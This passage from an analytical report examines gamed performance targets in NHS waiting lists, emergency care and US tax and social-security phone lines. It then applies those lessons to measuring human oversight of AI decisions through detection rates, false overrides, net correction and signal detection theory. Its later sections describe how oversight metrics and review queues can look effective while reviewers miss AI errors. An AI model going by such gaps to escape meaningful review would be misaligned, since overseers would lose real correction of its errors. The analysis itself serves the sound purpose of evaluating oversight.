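This is good evidence that many of the removals reflect real treatment, but weaker evidence about the rest. The reasons for unreported removals come from only 113,000 records, while there are about three million such removals a year. If hospitals are more likely to record a reason when they handle a case properly, the 49% figure would be too high for removals with no recorded reason.

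Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* quotes the health minister Karin Smyth telling Parliament that over 85% of removals result from patient care, a claim the table also qualifies. Hospitals report roughly that share of removals as completed cases, but only half of completed cases ended because treatment started. The claim is defensible if "care" includes an appointment at which the doctor decides against treatment.

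The increase in removals was large enough to account for most of the fall in the list. There were 3.18 million removals in 2025–26, according to an answer by the same minister in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). That is about 265,000 a month, compared with the 244,578 a month that Watson and Fisher calculated for the previous two years. The increase adds up to about 245,000 cases over the year, and the list fell by 312,463. This arithmetic doesn't establish that removals caused most of the fall, because referrals and completed cases also rose during the year, and some of the additional removals must have been patients whose treatment hospitals had recorded late.

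The waiting list fell by 87,000 in November 2025, and some of the press put this down to validation. *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, an analysis by the software company Gooroo, found that unreported removals were not particularly high that month.

The Office for Statistics Regulation takes a more moderate view than the annex. In its *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026), it concluded in March that the waiting-time figures met the official code, but asked for more clarity on unreported removals. In its reply to Andrew, it accepted that the figures do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those who left the list without treatment. The figures also do not show whether anyone who left later had to rejoin.

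Without that information, nobody can work out how many patients hospitals removed by mistake, and therefore whether the £33 payments did harm. NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* announced a study of the reasons for unreported removals, planned for summer and autumn 2026.

### Lives saved under the four-hour limit

The limit that led hospitals to keep patients waiting in ambulances may also have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimates that it cut affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14%.

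This was difficult to measure. The target applied to all English public hospitals, so there was no comparison group, and no systematic data on waits exist from before it began. Gruber and colleagues describe their solution in a 2019 manuscript with the same headline results. They use "bunching", a method that economists first developed to study how people respond to tax thresholds:

1. They plot how many patients leave the emergency department at each point in time. There is a very large spike right at four hours.
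2. They estimate what the curve would look like without a target, using the waits far enough from four hours for the target not to have affected them.
3. They compare the two curves. The surplus just before four hours consists of patients who would otherwise have left later. On average, these patients left 59 minutes sooner.
4. They calculate what mortality to expect before the limit if these patients had joined the group but the target had not changed anyone's care. They attribute the difference between that figure and actual mortality to the target.

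The target distorted medical decisions, as critics had predicted. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people. Gruber and colleagues describe the extra admissions as placeholders to meet the target, because they involved so little inpatient care. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%. Fewer patients died, even though the extra admissions were close to empty responses.

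The fourth step assumes that staff's choice of whom to hurry was unrelated to patients' risk of dying. Gruber and colleagues compared the patients on several recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference. This supports the assumption but cannot confirm it, because doctors notice things that they don't record. If they hurried the patients who looked likelier to recover, mortality before the limit would fall even if nobody's chances had improved. False departure times are less of a worry for the mortality result, because they would exaggerate the 21 minutes but would not affect who survived.

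If the target did save lives, the cause could have been the shorter waits or the additional admissions. To separate the two, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Only the target's effect on waits varied with how severely ill patients were, and only its effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were. The fall in mortality varied with severity and not with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits were responsible. Most of the reduction was also in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment. This part of the argument is less secure than the main estimate, and according to a VoxEU column about the study, "these effects are not causal".

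The 14% reduction is in deaths within 30 days. After a year the reduction was 3%, mainly because many more of the patients had died by then, so a similar number of lives saved was a smaller share of all deaths. The estimate also treats as given the computer systems and staff that hospitals had introduced to track waits, so it measures the effect of the incentive and does not predict what would happen if a government introduced or abolished such a target. Despite these limits, it is the best evidence that a speed target can do good while people game it.

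The government reduced the four-hour target from 98% of patients to 95% in 2010. Much longer waits are now common. In May 2026, over 50,000 people waited more than 12 hours on a trolley for a place on a ward, according to the Nuffield Trust.

### How far AI review resembles emergency care

Delay itself harms a patient with a heart attack, so giving the same treatment an hour sooner does some good. Reviewing an AI decision sooner helps correct errors only if the review can change the decision, so the reviewer must be able to spot an error while there is still time to act on it.

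Some reviews do keep people waiting. If a hospital holds back an AI-written scan report until a radiologist has checked it, the patient waits too, and a time limit could help for the same reason as in the emergency department. But here the review causes the delay, and the hospital could eliminate that delay by sending the reports out unchecked. A short wait for approval therefore shows that the check delays patients only a little, while whether the check is worth having depends on what the radiologist finds.

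Time pressure may also affect reviewers differently from doctors. Doctors ordered more tests under the four-hour limit, whereas the easiest way for a reviewer to save time is to look at less of the case. The people affected are also less able to notice a cursory review. English patients could report in a survey how long they had waited, which exposed the gap in the official figures, but a rejected job applicant cannot know whether a recruiter spent ten minutes on the application or never opened it.

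The inspectors' test for ambulance times, looking for a cluster just inside the limit, would also work on a reviewer's log. If reviewers have five minutes per case and many closures fall in the last ten seconds, the limit is probably affecting either their work or their records. We can't tell from the cluster alone whether the effect is good or bad. In ambulance services a similar cluster came from altered records, and in emergency departments it included patients who had left sooner and were less likely to die. Bevan and Hamblin suggest publishing ambulance response times alongside the share of cardiac arrest patients whose circulation returns. If response times fell but that share stayed the same, someone should find out why the times fell.

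The English experience with categories and removals applies almost unchanged to AI review queues, which are also waiting lists. If each team decides which AI decisions are urgent, comparing the teams' response times on urgent cases means little. The log should also record why each case left the queue: a reviewer confirmed the decision, a reviewer changed it, someone withdrew the case, or the time ran out and the AI's decision stood. All four shorten the queue, but only the first two involve a review. Recording the reason when each case closes is far easier than reconstructing it years later, as NHS England is now trying to do.

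## What telephone service targets did

A telephone helpline resembles a queue of AI decisions more closely than a hospital does. Requests arrive unpredictably, a person handles each one in a few minutes, and software logs the times. Call centres have long used these logs to manage their work, and four measures are common.

Average speed of answer is the average time a call waits in a queue before an employee answers, and average handle time is the average length of the calls employees take. The 80/20 standard is a service level of 80% of calls answered within 20 seconds. First-call resolution measures the result of calls. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax service, defines it as the share of calls in which the employee solves the problem without transferring, escalating, pausing or returning the call.

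| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | Time on hold after the first answer, and often the callers who hang up |
| Average handle time | Whether the caller has to ring again |
| 80/20 standard | How long the other 20% wait |
| First-call resolution | Callers who never got through, and wrong answers that callers believed |

### A wait of zero minutes

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a national phone line for questions about benefits. If the expected wait is over five minutes, callers can hang up and have an employee call them back. When SSA calculates its average speed of answer, it counts anyone who accepts the first such offer as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. SSA reasons that these callers are not actively waiting on hold. The rule and the waits below come from SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone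 Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general.

| Average, in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Wait for callers who held | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

Over the whole year to September 2025, the reported average was 15 minutes and the average wait for a callback was 108.6 minutes.

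A weighted average explains most of the gap. During the year, employees spoke to 9.3 million callers who had held and 23.8 million whom they rang back, or 28 and 72 in every hundred. With those shares and September's waits, the average is:

callbacks counted as zero: (28 × 19 + 72 × 0) ÷ 100 ≈ 5 minutes

callbacks counted in full: (28 × 19 + 72 × 62) ÷ 100 ≈ 50 minutes

The first result is a little below the official 7 minutes. September's shares may have differed from the year's, and some people hold for a while before accepting a later offer of a callback, and SSA does count that time.

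The fifty-minute figure overstates the inconvenience, because people can get on with their day while they wait for a callback. But SSA cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of the day and records them as abandoned calls. About 25 million calls that year ended without service, including these cancelled callbacks, calls where the caller hung up and calls that got a busy message. The averages exclude the time these callers spent waiting.

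SSA still has a good case that service improved. SSA OIG recalculated the monthly figures, found them accurate and reached the same conclusion, which the table supports. An average that counts callbacks as zero can fall because more people accept them, but callers who held and callers who wanted a callback both waited much less by September. The agency overstated its case only in its press release, Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), which describes the drop from 30 minutes to 7 as a fall in "the average wait time".

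Some of the improvement may have worsened service elsewhere. From July 2025, SSA assigned about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the reported average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Employees do not serve visitors at their own offices on the days they work the line. SSA says it has seen no major problems at those offices, but the auditors did not check. Also in July, SSA removed callback wait times from its performance website but kept the average speed of answer.

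Reviewers of AI decisions could produce the same effect by sending an automatic message that someone will look at the case later, if the measured response time ends when that message is sent.

### 73% or 21%

For over two decades the US tax service, the IRS, judged its phone lines by a "Level of Service", which is roughly the share of calls routed to employees that reach one. The measure leaves out calls to lines outside the Accounts Management department, calls that the phone system sends to an automated response, and calls from people who hang up before they enter a queue.

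In the 2026 filing season, the months when most people send in their tax returns, the Level of Service was 73%. IRS employees answered 9.9 million of the 48.1 million calls received that season, or 21%. Both figures come from *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers with problems. The 73% excludes two of the three busiest lines. One is for people who cannot pay their tax in full, and employees answered 31% of its calls after an average wait of 45 minutes. The other is for people whose returns the IRS has suspended on suspicion of identity theft, and employees answered 19% of its calls.

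The 21% is not a fair measure of service either, because some callers only wanted information that a recording or a voicebot could give them. It is uncertain how many of them got it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cites surveys in which only about half of taxpayers found the voicebot for refund enquiries helpful. The 73% has a further weakness, because the Taxpayer Advocate Service points out that the Level of Service includes calls in which the employee could not answer the question.

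TIGTA found a similar gap in 2024, when the Level of Service was 88% on the 33 main lines but 63% on all 60 lines with staff. Reported waits also understated how long transferred callers waited, because the IRS counts each transfer as a new call. If someone waits 3 minutes, gets transferred and waits another 17, the IRS counts two waits averaging 10 minutes. TIGTA asked the IRS to publish figures for all its lines throughout the year. The IRS declined, partly because, it said, the Level of Service does not provide information about taxpayers' experience.

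In January 2026 the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, proposed replacing the Level of Service with a set of measures that would include first-call resolution. The IRS had just replaced the Level of Service with an "Assistor Service Rate". According to *2026 Filing Season* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the new rate uses the old formula but adds live text chats. The season had only about 12,000 chat sessions, so the GAO treats the two measures as comparable.

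Frank Bisignano, who runs both the IRS and SSA, also announced agency-wide figures for speed of answer, abandoned calls and time on the line. In *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, Johnson and Holtzblatt think these could be an improvement if the IRS explains how it calculates them. SSA's treatment of callbacks is a good reason to want that explanation.

The IRS planned a broader "Customer Response Rate" for October 2026. It adds answered calls and chats to closed paper cases and divides the total by everything received. The IRS describes this as the percentage of inquiries resolved, although an answered call would count no matter what the employee said. The Taxpayer Advocate Service replies in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* that the rate must also measure whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

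### The price of a quick answer

The IRS also lowered its goal for answering calls from 85% to 70%. It was short of staff, and Collins had argued that the high goal did harm. The employees who answer the phones also handle letters and paper cases, and they cannot switch smoothly between the two. During filing seasons they had spent up to 34% of their time waiting for the phone to ring. In 2023 they waited nearly 1.3 million hours, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service calculated that they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time. People with unresolved cases then call again.

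After the change, the average wait on the main lines rose from 3 minutes to 8. The backlog of letters fell from 7.6 million to 6.8 million, even though more letters arrived than the year before. IRS officials told GAO that answering a smaller share of calls had freed employees to work on the letters. The lower service level probably improved the service as a whole, but made it worse for people who needed to phone.

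Some idle time is unavoidable because calls arrive at random. Suppose, for illustration, that a call centre receives 100 calls an hour and each takes six minutes, which makes ten hours of work every hour. Ten employees could do it only if the calls arrived in perfect order. Call centres usually estimate how many they need with the Erlang C formula, which assumes random arrivals and callers who never hang up:

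share answered within 20 seconds = 1 − P × exp(−20(c − a)/h)

Here c is the number of employees, a is the hours of work that arrive each hour, h is the handle time in seconds, and P is the chance that everyone is busy when a call comes in.

| Employees | Handle time | Answered within 20 seconds | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 minutes | 60% | 17% |
| 13 | 6 minutes | 76% | 23% |
| 14 | 6 minutes | 86% | 29% |
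| 13 | 5.5 minutes | 86% | 29% |

To meet the 80/20 standard, the manager can hire a fourteenth employee or get the existing thirteen to finish each call half a minute sooner. Shorter calls seem to cost nothing, so a promise about waiting times easily turns into pressure to keep calls short. But if the hurry causes nine more people in every hundred to ring again, there are 109 calls of 5.5 minutes, and the total is back to ten hours of work. The nine extra calls would still count as calls answered.

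Employees under such pressure can also pass a difficult caller to a colleague. ICMI, a trade publisher for call centres, describes one centre's scorecard meant to discourage this. Each call starts at 80 points. An employee can earn up to 20 more by finishing well under the usual time, but loses 20 for transferring the caller. After the centre introduced the scorecard, the median transfer rate in its queue for online banking access fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months.

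The drop suggests that employees could have avoided about a third of the transfers, provided the callers they kept got the help they needed. An employee can also avoid the penalty by keeping a caller who needs a specialist. Even with the penalty, a very quick transfer can earn 80 points, the same as solving the problem slowly.

### Listening to the calls

All of these figures can be calculated without listening to a call. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings from five IRS lines, made between February and May 2025, and judged that 52 of the callers (26%) did not receive quality service. All 200 callers had reached an employee, so they would all be counted as successes if the measure were calls answered.

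| Problem | Calls |
|---|---|
| The call dropped, the employee ended it early or a promised transfer did not happen | 22 |
| Long time on hold during the call | 20 |
| Inaccurate information | 14 |
| Discourteous service | 7 |

Some calls had more than one problem. Each of the 20 long holds lasted more than 7 minutes, and the longest lasted 35. These holds would not affect the average speed of answer, which counts only the time before an employee first picks up.

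In five of the 22 calls in the first row, the employee disconnected before resolving the issue. IRS managers said that system faults, human error or an employee deliberately ending the call could cause disconnections. The audit does not link the disconnections to pressure on handle time, so they are evidence that answered calls can fail, but not that speed targets caused these calls to fail. The IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that it cannot reliably tell who ended a call without extensive manual review of recordings.

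Only 7% of the callers got inaccurate information, and TIGTA concluded that answers were generally accurate. In Accounts Management, 34 of 100 calls were deficient, compared with 18 of 100 in Compliance Services. TIGTA estimates from these rates that about a million of the 3.8 million recorded calls were deficient, but the margins are wide because the sample was small. The range for Accounts Management alone is about 507,000 to 1.14 million deficient calls.

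People who judge calls also make mistakes. In 2019 TIGTA rechecked the work of the IRS's own quality reviewers and found that they had misjudged accuracy in 7.2% of a sample of tax-law calls and 4.3% of account calls. If reviewers make mistakes about as often as the employees they check, a change of one or two points in the accuracy score may reflect the reviewers' errors more than the employees' performance. Finding errors also doesn't ensure that anyone corrects their causes. The IRS's own reviews kept identifying the same problems between 2020 and 2025, and TIGTA notes that the rules did not require anyone to check that corrective actions were completed or adequate.

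Tesla's random checks on its remote operators work in much the same way. Such checks need a clear standard for a good response, like the written IRS procedures the auditors used.

### Who says the problem is solved

Of the four measures, only first-call resolution concerns what the caller got out of the call, but somebody has to decide whether the problem was solved. Employees who judge their own calls have a reason to say it was. Callers know whether the matter feels settled, but may not know whether the tax advice was right. Software can check for repeat calls instead, but it then counts a problem as solved whenever the caller doesn't call back.

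SSA surveys callers after their calls and asks whether it resolved their issue on the first contact. Of those who answered, 87% said it had. The survey is open only to people who spoke to an employee. About 33 million calls reached an employee that year, while 25 million ended without service. Even if the 87% is right for all 33 million, only 29 million of the 58 million calls were resolved, or half. This is a share of calls, not people, since many who gave up must have got through later. The Taxpayer Advocate Service makes a similar complaint about the IRS's surveys, which miss people whose calls were disconnected.

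First-call resolution rates also depend on the definition used. TIGTA does not count a transferred call as resolved on the first call. The IRS transferred about a third of its calls unresolved in the 2024 fiscal year, so its rate under that definition could not have exceeded about 67%, even though some transfers are necessary, such as those to reach an interpreter. SSA reports that its employees do not transfer callers at all, so comparing its 87% with an IRS rate under TIGTA's definition would show little about which agency solves more problems.

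If software counts a problem as solved when the caller doesn't ring back, the total depends on how long it checks for repeat calls. Suppose 100 people ring and employees solve 70 of their problems. Of the other 30 people, ten ring again within a day, ten more within a week and five more within a month, while the last five give up. The software would count 90 problems as solved if it checked for a day, 80 if it checked for a week and 75 if it checked for a month.

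| Repeat calls count for | First-call resolution |
|---|---|
| One day | 90% |
| Seven days | 80% |
| 30 days | 75% |

A manager could raise the score from 75% to 90% by shortening the period, without solving any more problems. Lengthening it brings the score closer to the true 70%, but the figure arrives later, and a call about something new may count as a repeat. Even 30 days can be too short. In the 2026 filing season, more than a million taxpayers had late refunds and waited about five and a half weeks on average. A taxpayer who is wrongly told that a refund is on its way may not call again until the period has ended.

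Measuring reviewers by how often a case comes back would have the same flaw, but worse. A taxpayer eventually notices that the refund has not arrived, but the agent's wrong "No" to the car in Austin would count as resolved on first contact unless the car asked again.

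## Defining good oversight as the correction of errors

Somebody has to compare the agent's "No" in Austin with the right answer to count it as a failure. Speed and availability figures don't include that comparison, and neither do most checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an auditor might check under the EU's AI Act, such as whether the reviewer has had training and knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. An organisation could pass every check while its reviewers missed most of the errors.

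Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk AI systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective if human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". On this view, good oversight removes more harm by correcting errors than it adds by causing them. Although a checklist can't replace a test for this effect, Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that such testing takes far more work and that results from one setting may not carry over to another.

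### The four outcomes of a review

The AI's decision is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it, so every review has one of four outcomes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer overrides 30 of the 50 wrong decisions and 30 of the 950 correct ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision stands: 920 | Wrong override: 30 |
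| **AI is wrong** | Missed error: 20 | Detected error: 30 |

A reviewer can detect an error without correcting it. For example, a radiologist may rightly reject the AI's diagnosis and then make a different wrong one. Suppose the reviewer finds the right answer in 24 of the 30 cases where they detected an error. These numbers give five measures.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
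| Detection rate | Detected errors ÷ all wrong AI decisions | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| False override rate | Wrong overrides ÷ all correct AI decisions | 30 ÷ 950 ≈ 3.2% |
| Share of overrides that were warranted | Detected errors ÷ all overrides | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
| Share of detected errors put right | Errors put right ÷ detected errors | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| Net correction | Errors removed − errors added | 24 − 30 = −6 |

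This reviewer catches most of the errors and rarely overrides a correct decision, yet the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 56. The reviewer missed 20 of the original errors, replaced 6 with different wrong answers and introduced 30 new errors by overriding correct decisions. Correct AI decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false override rate produces many new errors.

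A detection rate of 60% is not especially low. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

The same reviewer can be useful with one AI system and harmful with another. The table keeps the reviewer's rates fixed and changes only how often the AI is wrong.

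| AI errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors removed | Errors added | Net correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 28 | +20 |
| 50 | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| 10 | 5 | 31 | −26 |

In general, a review reduces the number of errors only if

false override rate < detection rate × share put right × (wrong AI decisions ÷ correct AI decisions)

In the example, the reviewer's false override rate of 3.2% exceeds the limit on the right-hand side, which is about 2.5%. If the AI made only 10 errors per 1,000 decisions, the limit would be about 0.5%. The reviewer's rates would probably change too, since people tend to accept more advice from an AI that performs well. The reviewer would then make fewer false overrides but also catch fewer errors.

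*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyses yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. A reviewer improves accuracy only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, which limits how many overrides can help. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 decisions, at most 10 overrides can be correct. A reviewer who makes more than 20 must get more than half of them wrong and do worse than the AI alone.

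People sometimes introduce more errors than they correct. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues and found that participants in one group had correctly overridden 4.1% of the AI's recommendations and wrongly overridden 10.0%. This made their decisions about six percentage points less accurate than the AI's.

A positive net correction can also result from luck. Suppose the AI is right in seven of ten decisions, and a reviewer who can't tell right from wrong accepts seven at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18% chance that accuracy improves anyway. A manager who judges each reviewer on only ten cases may therefore mistake lucky guesses for skill.

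### Weighing one error against another

Net correction gives all errors equal weight, though they are seldom equally harmful. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. Suppose each uncorrected AI error causes 10 units of harm and each wrong override causes 1. The six cases in which the reviewer replaced one wrong answer with another count as uncorrected errors.

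harm without review = 50 × 10 = 500

harm with review = (20 + 6) × 10 + 30 × 1 = 290

The reviewer adds six errors but still removes 42% of the harm. If the weights were reversed, with 1 for a surviving AI error and 10 for a wrong override, harm would rise from 50 to 326. The reviewer's work is the same in both calculations, so anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can choose the conclusion. An organisation should therefore set the weights before it collects the data. Reviewers also need to know them in advance, because how sure they should be before overriding the AI depends on the weights.

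People will disagree about whether 10 to 1 is right, and an employer may weigh a wrongful rejection differently from the applicant, so it helps to publish the break-even point as well. In this example, the review removes 24 errors and adds 30, so it reduces harm if a wrong override is less than 0.8 times (24 ÷ 30) as harmful as an AI error left uncorrected. People who disagree on the exact ratio may still agree that it is below 0.8.

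Weights can also be hidden in a standard formula. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the F-score, a common measure in machine learning, to reviewed decisions:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of accepted AI decisions that were correct, recall is the share of correct AI decisions that the reviewer accepted, and β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. At β = 1, the example scores about 97.4% with or without the reviewer. At β = 0.5, where accepting a wrong decision counts as worse than overriding a correct one, the reviewer raises the score from 96.0% to 97.7%. Choosing β is a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is, and that judgment is left undefended when a report gives an F-score without explaining the choice.

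### Ability and caution

Some reviewers miss errors because wrong decisions look the same to them as correct ones. Others notice that something is odd but want more evidence before they act. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to tell these two groups apart. In this theory, sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

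The theory starts from the idea that each AI decision strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some correct decisions look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong and correct decisions, and response bias is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. If impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, both can be calculated from rates already in the table:

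sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

response bias = −[z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the reviewer in the example, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(3.2%) is about −1.86. Sensitivity is therefore about 2.1 and response bias about 0.8. The positive bias means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

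OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, illustrates the difference with a memory test. One person correctly classifies 84% of the faces seen before and 84% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. The second person's average score is only 74%, but both have a sensitivity of 2, which means their memories are equally good and they differ only in their threshold for saying they recognise a face.

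A manager who wants fewer missed errors needs to know whether a reviewer has low sensitivity or is too cautious, because the remedies differ. Low sensitivity calls for better information, training or more time per case. Excess caution calls for different instructions or incentives, such as ending a rule that requires a written explanation only for overrides. Urging a reviewer with low sensitivity to override more often would backfire. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a reviewer could reach a detection rate of 60% only by wrongly overriding about 380 of the 950 correct decisions.

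Whether a reviewer is too cautious depends on the weights. The next table shows how the reviewer in the example would perform at different thresholds, with the same sensitivity and still correcting 80% of detected errors.

| Response bias | Errors detected | Wrong overrides | Errors after review | Harm at 10 to 1, to the nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 138 | 154 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 69 | 89 | 270 |
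| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 56 | 290 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 5 | 42 | 370 |

If missing an AI error counts 10 times as much as wrongly overriding the AI, this reviewer should override slightly more often, but if all errors count equally, the reviewer should override less often. At a threshold of 1.5, the detection rate would fall to about a third, but only 42 errors would remain, fewer than the AI makes alone. A high detection rate is therefore not always a sign of good oversight.

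These calculations need cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because a test made up entirely of AI errors cannot distinguish an excellent reviewer from one who overrides everything. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens often in small samples. OECS describes the usual fix, counting half a case in place of zero, but recommends a better test with more cases where possible.

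### Appropriate reliance

Researchers often ask whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, meaning that they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that detection and false override rates, which seem to measure this, cannot distinguish good judgment from coincidence. Someone who accepts a correct decision may have assessed the advice well, or may already have had the same answer in mind.

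Their solution is to ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They leave out cases where both gave the same answer and calculate two rates from the rest:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

relative AI reliance = wrong answers given up for right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

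Suppose two reviewers each correct 24 of 50 AI errors. The first had the right answer in 40 of the 50 cases before seeing the AI's decision but gave it up in 16, for a relative self-reliance of 60%. The second had the right answer in only 24 cases and kept it every time, for a relative self-reliance of 100%. Net correction would be the same for both on these 50 cases, even though the first reviewer deferred to the AI too often and the second needs to learn more about the subject.

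Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. By design, the AI was wrong about half of the reviews. When it highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a barely statistically significant increase. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, from 72% to 69%. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably worse at resisting bad advice. An overall accuracy score would not have separated these two effects.

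Requiring an independent human judgment before the AI's has practical drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people who have to commit to an answer may then cling to it. The method also means doing much of the work by hand. Doing that for every case would defeat the purpose of using AI, so the method is better suited to a sample of cases.

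Researchers also have not settled on a common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten compared only the final decision with the AI's advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the AI's influence helped or hurt. If a person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer, the first approach would count a success and Schemmer's would leave the case out. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the typical scores are a poor benchmark for radiologists or experienced recruiters.

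Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The agent in Austin had a handover task, with no AI error to detect, so the natural measure is the share of the cars' requests that agents answer correctly.

The middle level is error detection, which the four-cell table describes. At the highest level, synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the same condition to define appropriate reliance. The reviewer in the example doesn't meet this condition, because the AI alone is right in 95.0% of cases and the reviewed decisions are right in 94.4%.

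Synergy also requires comparing the reviewed output with what the person would achieve without the AI, which net correction leaves out. Suppose a review raises accuracy from 95% to 96%, but the person would have been right 98% of the time alone. The review is worth having, but using the AI lowers accuracy overall. Speed or cost may still justify using the AI, but the organisation should then admit that it is accepting more errors. Where some errors are much worse than others, these comparisons should use harm instead of accuracy.

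### When the right answer is disputed

Every formula so far requires knowing which AI decisions were wrong. In practice, an organisation has to choose a reference answer, which it will treat as correct when it scores a decision.

Later events are the most convincing reference where they are available. If the AI clears a payment and the account holder reports a theft the next day, the error is clear without a committee to judge it. But if the AI approves a loan and the reviewer overrides it, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so later events cannot show whether the override was a mistake. A known result can also mislead, because approving a loan with a 5% risk of default may be a sound decision even though one in twenty such loans will default.

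An expert panel can judge cases that later events do not settle, such as a scan of a patient who never came back. But if three of five radiologists see a tumour and two do not, a majority vote would mark a reviewer wrong for agreeing with two qualified experts. Panels also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the scores substantially. If a panel misjudges 2% of the 1,000 decisions at random, it will mark 19 of the correct ones as wrong and one of the wrong ones as correct, and so count 68 errors. A perfect reviewer, who overrides exactly the 50 real errors, would seem to detect only 49 of the 68, or 72%.

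Checking a decision against a rule is often the quickest test, and in Austin traffic law determined the right answer. But if an employer requires five years of continuous experience, an AI may reject an applicant whose five years include a break to care for a child. A reviewer who lets the application through has made a wrong override when judged by the rule, but may have corrected an injustice when judged by the rule's purpose, if that is to find experienced staff. Scoring reviewers by the rule would teach them to repeat any flaws in it.

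Fairness makes the choice even harder. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory can also describe how people detect unfair decisions, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Suppose 60% of one group's applicants and 40% of another's meet a job's requirements. Accepting all the qualified applicants and no others treats equally qualified people alike, but it gives the groups different acceptance rates, which is unfair by another common definition. Reviewers using different definitions would override different decisions, and each could claim to have detected 100% of the unfair ones.

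Correction can still be measured, but a score means little unless the organisation names the reference answer behind it. Like the weights, the reference should be fixed in advance. A panel should also be free to mark cases as disputed, so that the organisation can calculate the detection rate from the clear cases and report separately how often reviewers faced a disputed one. If half the cases are disputed, the organisation's main problem is probably that nobody has agreed on what the AI is supposed to decide.

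### What else oversight is for

A more basic objection is that correcting errors is only part of the purpose of oversight. In a talk summarised in Langer and colleagues' seminar report, Lauber-Rönsberg listed objectives besides reducing risk, including accountability and human autonomy. Four purposes seem hardest to measure by net correction.

Accountability means someone has to answer for a decision. If a hospital's AI recommends the wrong treatment, the patient may reasonably want a person to explain what happened and accept responsibility, even if no reviewer could have caught the error.

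A hearing matters to the person affected even if it does not change the result. Someone whose benefit claim the AI correctly refused may still deserve to put their case to a person and receive reasons. The four-cell table records no value from that conversation, because the AI's decision was correct and did not change.

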